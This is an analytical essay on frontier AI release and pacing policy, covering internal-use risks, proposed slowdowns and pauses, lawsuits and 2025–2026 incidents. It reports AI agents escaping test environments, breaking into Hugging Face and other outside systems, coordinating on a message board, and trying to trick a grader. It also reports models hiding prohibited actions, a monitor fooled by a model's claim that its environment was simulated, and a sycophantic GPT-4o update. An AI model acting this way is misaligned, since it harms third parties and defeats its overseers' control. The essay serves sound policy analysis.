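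By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of the plan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in avoiding the daily competition of the market, but that the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time to build. He also placed more value than before on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He said he would expect to release superintelligence in stages even under the original plan. The concern about time is partly financial, since a company without products depends on patient investors. But his reason for gradual release is close to OpenAI's main argument for regular release, and he had no product to promote when he gave it.

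### Dangers that begin before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made the main safety objection in January 2025, that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Many companies at the time concentrated on testing models before release, which METR argued makes sense when most of the danger comes from customers.

A spy or criminal could steal a model's weights. An employee could misuse the model, perhaps for political reasons, when nobody outside the company knows it exists. The model could also pursue goals that its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging their research or copying itself to other computers. Withdrawing a model ends the risk from customers, and stopping internal use ends the risk from employees, but the weights can be stolen as long as they exist. METR therefore compared developers of powerful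 AI with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security from the start.

Mythos Preview provided some support for this a year later. Anthropic called it its best-aligned model so far "by essentially all available measures". Yet early internal versions sometimes took actions that Anthropic had clearly prohibited and, more rarely, seemed to hide them. In a separate report on internal use, Anthropic considered the risk that a model could use its access to tamper with the company's systems, for example by altering safety research results. It judged this risk very low but higher than for earlier models. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Fortune (2026) reported.

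Withholding a model prevents misuse by customers, but as METR objected, it is not enough, because theft, internal misuse and misalignment are dangers whether or not the company releases the model. METR wanted companies to keep testing models before release. It also asked them to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, to secure the weights before building a stronger model, and to monitor internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a small step of this kind. A day is a short time to judge a model that staff will use for months, and Anthropic found some of the problems in its safety process only after internal use had begun.

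### What delay does to the gap

*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that delay can make things worse. It divides the path to an AI takeover into two stages. In the first, a company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor, and in the second, it releases the successor. If the first model has harmful goals, it can pass them on to the successor before the company tests the successor for release. The successor may be able to appear safe in those tests, and competitors' progress will push the company to release it anyway.

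While companies hold their strongest models back, the public falls behind. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At that rate, a company that released each model a year late would have internal models nearly six times as capable, on that measure, as its public ones. If a rival then released a model as strong as the internal ones, the public would face the whole jump at once.

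The essay argues that the effect of delaying public release depends on the type of danger and the time period. Delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but its effect over the next one to five years is unclear because public use also teaches defenders about the risks. Beyond that, delay seems likely to be harmful. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models nearly able to automate AI research, it even favors releasing them publicly before using them for that research.

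The essay applies this reasoning to Mythos Preview and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That may be true, but Anthropic restricted the model mainly to prevent a wave of ordinary break-ins, and by the essay's own reasoning, delay should help over a few months. The public also received a model of the same class 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview, so the gap was fairly small. The essay's objection is much stronger against the proposal Axios described, in which the best models might never leave the company.

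A company can also reduce the danger of surprise by publishing what a model can do while restricting who can use it. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Mythos Preview, so governments and software makers knew roughly what was coming. According to the essay, however, a limited release misses most of the benefits, because widespread use shows what a model can really do and makes more people aware of it. But public release also lets competitors use the model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field. This is a serious drawback, and according to the essay possibly the largest.

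### Who holds the withheld power

Restricting a model gives the company and its chosen partners abilities that others lack. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic could, in theory, have used the flaws Mythos Preview found instead of reporting them. The public had to trust the company not to. All the launch partners Anthropic named were American organisations, most of them large companies. METR adds that secrecy prevents people from protecting themselves. People who know that a model can produce convincing fake photographs, for example, can be more suspicious of images even if they never use the model.

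Supporters of restriction can answer that security work benefits people who have no access to the model. When the Linux Foundation or Apple repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no partner in the programme. The argument is weaker for other abilities, such as financial trading or political persuasion, because a company that used a restricted model for these would produce nothing like a security update that outsiders could use.

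Public release does not necessarily spread the most dangerous abilities. The public gained a much better programming assistant in June 2026, but Anthropic still decided who could use the hacking skills that had led it to restrict Mythos Preview.

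## The case for slowing or stopping capability research

Restricting a model's release does not slow the research that produced it, and the company can still use the model to build a successor. Some people therefore want to slow or stop the research itself. Supporters of pacing want companies to keep developing more capable models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Supporters of a pause want companies to stop, at least until they know how to build much more capable systems safely.

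By summer 2026, pacing had considerable support among the people who build the models. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They warned that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Pachocki and Kaplan, who have since published their companies' pretraining loss, both signed.

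### Amodei's proposals

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model would fail. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that a slowdown had become necessary.

AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which supports this claim, although the estimate is uncertain.

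Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The economic damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody can check this forecast yet, but other companies, including Anthropic, had also had incidents, though milder ones.

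His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, so that outsiders could verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step because it could do so without anyone else's agreement.

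In his November essay, Amodei outlined a US law that would take this further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

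The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may become possible soon and that no company should do it. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could lengthen it. The wait would give staff and evaluators time to find a model's faults before they could carry over to later models.

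Amodei's last principle is to control the overall pace, and he suggests two ways to do this. A regulator could cap the computing power companies use for AI research, or block models that reach a given level of capability until their safeguards catch up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

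The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, prefers the cap because the alternative requires somebody to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Lifland (2026) writes for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the science of risk assessment is still too immature to avoid disputes over such judgements. But he wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

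Inspectors could check a cap on computing power more easily, but the cap would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the same chips. Mowshowitz quotes a member of METR, who posts as Tenobrus, as saying that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power. A regulator might therefore have to keep lowering the cap.

### What the companies have done themselves

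Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, if a model "advances the frontier", Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors.

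The company separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for them. It also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The release pause keeps finished models from the public, while the six-week pretraining delay postpones the creation of a new one, though Johnson presents the two as a single decision.

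A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question, but only if Anthropic showed them how it divides its computing power. In October, Anthropic had barred METR from assessing how much of it went to capabilities and how much to safety.

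OpenAI has also paused training after security failures. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company stopped its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. After its agents escaped again in September, OpenAI paused training a second time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements OpenAI had made since the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

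These pauses are some evidence that a company can stop training for a while and stay competitive. In late October, OpenAI's best public model was still within a point of Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index. However, that model came from work done before the pauses, so any lasting setback would appear only in later releases.

### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project has used its model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate what such measures would achieve. Lifland reports the results for two milestones: an AI system that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and a system that can do nearly all white-collar work.

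| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

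The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small. Lifland calls this assumption generous. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that companies maintain it throughout the period when AI is accelerating its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Each figure is the middle of a wide range of simulated outcomes. Lifland also suspects that the simulation slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

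The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of the research continues. Suppose a new model would make a company's research 10% faster. If the model arrives six weeks late, the company loses about four days of progress. It recovers part of that loss because the delayed run uses methods its researchers improved during those six weeks. Meanwhile, the company can keep making its existing models more capable through post-training. It can also move the idle computing power to other work, as OpenAI mostly did when it restricted its Astra models in August.

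A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, and because the setback grows as models become more useful for research. If a new model speeds up research by 10%, using the old one for another 14 days sets the company back by a little over a day, compared with a week if the new model would double the speed. Several such waits could add up to the delays in the table.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and in commercial terms he is right, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's wait might also achieve less than the table indicates if its rivals don't wait too, because one of them could reach the milestones first.

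Even the longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, is much shorter than the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei hopes for. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, it adds about two months before AI research is fully automated. The rest would have to come from limiting the overall pace of capability research.

### Limits based on perplexity

Any such limit needs a measure of how capable a model is. Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If he is right, a limit on the predictor would limit everything that developers build on it. Unlike a cap on computing power, it would also cover more efficient training methods, which lower perplexity without requiring more chips.

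Eight days later, on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman describe the kind of limit the company has in mind. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because AI speeds up science and helps defend against cyberattacks, and they credit competition with giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. But they want evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Before passing each new capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and people's own capabilities grew.

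Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). His criticism is too harsh if someone outside the company decides when a limit may rise, but it is reasonable if OpenAI decides for itself, since a company under commercial pressure can always become more confident.

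Perplexity has two known weaknesses as a basis for shared limits. Companies' figures are hard to compare, and a limit on pretraining leaves out whatever a model gains later. Vladimir Ivanov tested how much the second weakness matters. For Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well their base models predicted text. He then fitted a formula to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

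score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

Ivanov estimated the constant c, the yearly rise in scores among models with the same log-perplexity, at 6.9 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so c equals 52% of their rate of improvement, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

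The pace might fall by less than half, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into post-training. Ivanov also warns that his result may not apply to closed models. Still, halving the pace would be a far larger slowdown than delaying one training run by six weeks, and Ivanov suggests that it might even be the right amount.

Ivanov's work partly answers the worry about comparisons. He adjusted for the different ways models divide text into tokens, and his result hardly changed whether he used code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. This also weakens Toby Ord's objection that OpenAI had measured its models on code, which recent models see more of in training. But Ivanov could run the tests himself because the weights were public. For closed models, an inspector would need access to every company's base model and a set of texts that none of the models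 had seen.

A company could also try to make its model's perplexity look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it can still be as capable as its developer likes. An inspector would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. A regulator would therefore do better to use perplexity alongside tests of what the finished model can do.

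### Whether companies may agree to slow down

On the day Amodei published his September essay, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Within a week, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to slow down, and that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

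The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Whatever the court decides, the case shows why a voluntary joint slowdown is difficult, since companies that agree to one may be sued. A company that instead slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

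Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them. Some critics distrust that request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's wish for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

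A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid both difficulties, because the companies would not need a private agreement and the leading company would not choose the pace. Amodei's November proposals are a step toward such a law. They became more realistic that month, when the Democrats won control of Congress. The party's leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

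### The case for a pause

The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. Its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company less than four months later.

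Amodei's objection to a slowdown in 2023 is persuasive for alignment research, which needs models worth studying. But the letter also asked for shared safety protocols, outside audits and stronger public oversight, all of which people could have worked on without a stronger model. More than three years later, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees, said the world still lacked the tools to control the pace.

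In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the six-month pause, the ban would have no fixed end date, but companies could keep improving weaker systems. Regulators would need to know when a system counts as superintelligent, which is difficult when companies can only roughly predict some of a new model's abilities.

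Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the help that AI may give to safety research. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and to prevent anyone from building systems that could threaten human existence until people know how to make them safe.

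This disagreement about time explains much of the difference between the two positions. A well-designed limit on the pace of research might provide enough time if alignment needs another year or two, but if it needs ten, modest delays would leave companies with much the same problem when dangerous systems arrived. Nobody can reliably measure how much alignment work remains, so each side relies heavily on judgement.

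### The lawsuit against five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue in their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

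The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law and also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they consider unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- attempts to build AI that matches or surpasses people in general
- the deployment of advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
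- the deployment of AI that breaks into other people's computers
- the deployment of AI that its developers might be unable to contain

Much of the complaint consists of the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". These statements make it hard for the companies to deny that they knew of the danger, but they are weaker evidence that a particular practice is illegal, which the plaintiffs still have to prove. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November.

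An order against all five companies would have an advantage over a voluntary pause because none of them would lose ground to the other four. But it would not bind developers in China or an American company that the plaintiffs had not sued.

In September, Florida made a narrower request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training of its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards.

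### Whether a pause is feasible

Amodei answers all of these proposals by calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the great benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely.

Part of the case against stopping depends on whether a company stops alone. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough numbers. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance to 60%, so Anthropic should continue. But if everyone paused and this gave researchers time to raise the chance to 90%, Anthropic should prefer the pause to leading. The calculation supports Amodei's refusal to stop alone but leaves open whether he should support a general pause.

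American companies could all stop together if Congress or a court required it, so China is the harder problem. If American research stopped and Chinese research continued at its current pace, Chinese developers, who are an estimated three to eight months behind, could catch up within a year. They might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but that is too uncertain to rely on.

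Lifland accepts that the American lead is much too short for the slowdown he wants, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Under his plan, the United States would pause first, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, and would also try to slow China down.

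The fallback makes the plan less reckless than a permanent unilateral halt. But the fallback depends on American officials recognising early enough that the talks had failed. A Chinese government that expected to overtake the United States would have a reason to prolong them. Both governments would also need a way to detect secret training runs. A pause might still be worth the risk if Lifland is right about alignment, because winning the race would not help a country that could not control what it had built.

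Amodei also wants talks with China, and in his November essay he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. In the meantime, he would keep strict controls on chip exports, and he does not think the US should wait for a treaty before showing restraint. Lifland objects that the essay rarely mentions international coordination, as if a domestic slowdown alone could make the risk very small.

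Their disagreement matters less for the first laws that Congress might pass. AI Futures Project acknowledges in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be better to begin with domestic regulation, although its long-term plan puts international coordination first. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and he wants the waiting period to be longer than 90 days.

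## Does public release teach enough to justify its risks?

A waiting period is useful only if staff and evaluators can find a model's faults without the public's help. OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that staff and evaluators often cannot, because people use models in ways no laboratory predicts. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 test that claim, including some in which the harm occurred before any release.

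### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This tendency to please is usually called sycophancy.

The fault came from post-training, in which OpenAI rewards answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new measure, together with other changes, weakened the one that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

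The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The small group of users given the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of other users, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions.

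By Sunday 27 April, after two days of full public use, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B test results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some releases early and said it would announce even small updates. It also learned how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

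The case supports OpenAI's argument, but less strongly than it first appears. Public use is especially good at revealing rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation in a week, the fault would appear about 5,000 times.

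GPT-4o's flattery was not rare, though, and OpenAI missed it because nobody was measuring it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, had an entire section on the subject. A simple test for flattery would probably have caught it before launch. The A/B test was also a small public release, and its result was misleading because clicks measure whether people liked a reply, not whether it was good for them.

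### Misuse after release

Real use ought to teach a company more about misuse than about ordinary faults, because criminals don't take part in its tests. In the summer of 2026 a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free tool that connects to a language model and uses it to carry out most stages of a hack with little human direction. The engineer said it was for authorised security testing.

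By November, attackers had used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They had also compromised a cloud backup service, exposing more than 2,250 customers' systems, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

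The developer removed ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse. But *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that copies, local variations and a paid version continued to spread. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet. By contrast, OpenAI had needed about a day to replace GPT-4o. ARTEX is a tool rather than a model, but a developer who publishes a model's weights has the same problem.

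Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike described another case at a conference in November. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

Laboratory tests had already shown that models could carry out long attacks. Real use showed who was carrying out such attacks, with which tools and against whom. Defenders can use that knowledge, but they got much of it from organisations that attackers had already harmed.

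To learn from a release, companies also have to record what happens. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap of nearly a year in Anthropic's safeguards, during which the company did not log the flagged conversations for review.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The harm in the Hugging Face incident came before release, which METR had warned in 2025 could happen. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing research models that it did not plan to sell. In July it gave several models very difficult hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. These models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full ability.

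Without anyone directing them to, the agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into outside systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has since released, played a smaller part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

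METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the exercises. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get past.

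OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the people who later led the response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
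| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | Staff investigated, traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day |

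OpenAI therefore had some of the evidence almost two months before it understood what the evidence meant. Public release would probably not have given an earlier warning, because the public versions of OpenAI's models have safeguards that were off in these tests. Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

OpenAI learned a great deal from the incident, which it calls a "warning shot". It has since tightened the isolation of its tests, restricted internet access and put much more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. When staff reread the records of an earlier training run, they found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. Those records existed before the attack, and OpenAI could have learned from them without a public release if it had had better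 monitoring and a reason to look.

According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the damage was small enough to repair, but a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover break-ins by its own models within days. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations the company managed to reach had not noticed.

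The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left an outside partner's test environment connected. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so it was on the public registry. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

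In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude. When Anthropic tested one new type of monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

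Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop. By September it had rerun that model from different points in the transcript. The model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original decision may have been luck. Anthropic now believed that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It acknowledged that its pre-release testing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

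That admission supports OpenAI's premise that laboratory tests miss serious faults. But Anthropic found these faults by rereading its own records, not through customers. It also calculated that the safeguards on the public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Safeguards make a release safer but hide some of the model's underlying behaviour, so the public may never see the most important faults.

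Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In August, AISI reported an incident from its own tests. It warned that harm could come from agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" as well as from people misusing public models, UKTN (2026) reports.

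### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In late September, Martin had written that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. Experts had still seen no such rise by 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Either attacks increased sharply in November, or investigators needed several weeks to recognise a rise that had begun in September.

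The NCSC attributed the change to tools such as ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to company-hosted models. The agency said that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. The agents had instead changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents search exhaustively and learn immediately from failure, but also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now.

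Other evidence points towards open models. According to the FBI, researchers who analysed attacker-controlled ARTEX installations found mostly Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable safeguards against this use. Loui likewise said many of the groups CrowdStrike tracks were getting good enough results from older models.

The newest closed models therefore do not seem to be the main cause of the rise, although they may have contributed. ARTEX can also use Claude and GPT models, and nobody has published the share of attacks that relied on resold access. Closed releases could contribute indirectly if developers of open models train on the closed models' outputs.

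Attackers' preference has two plausible explanations. If they avoid closed models because the safeguards work, a company can release a strong hosted model at modest risk. But if they choose whatever is cheap and good enough, they may move to stronger models as prices fall or defenders fix the easy flaws.

The size of the increase is also uncertain. Reuters surveyed 16 security firms, which reported that breaches had risen by 30% to 100% in a year, and some were turning away clients for lack of staff (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). The firms blamed AI, though not everyone in the industry agreed. The sample is small, and the firms sell protection against the problem they were describing. But Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the records of an attack, so the true number of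 AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any one firm can prove.

### What the cases can support

People outside the companies hear mostly about the faults that testing missed. If staff find 95 of a model's 100 serious faults before release and the public finds the other five, the 95 will rarely make the news, and the company's tests will look much worse than they are. Internal accidents can stay hidden too. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched its records, and the two organisations it contacted might never have learned of the break-ins.

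We also can't observe what would have happened without the releases. A few thousand volunteers might have noticed GPT-4o's flattery in a week. Attackers might have been just as active in autumn 2026 with the models of a year earlier, since ARTEX was new and people were finding flaws very quickly. Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, repaired more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. The timing of the rise doesn't show how much of it came from better models and how much from better tools and more known flaws.

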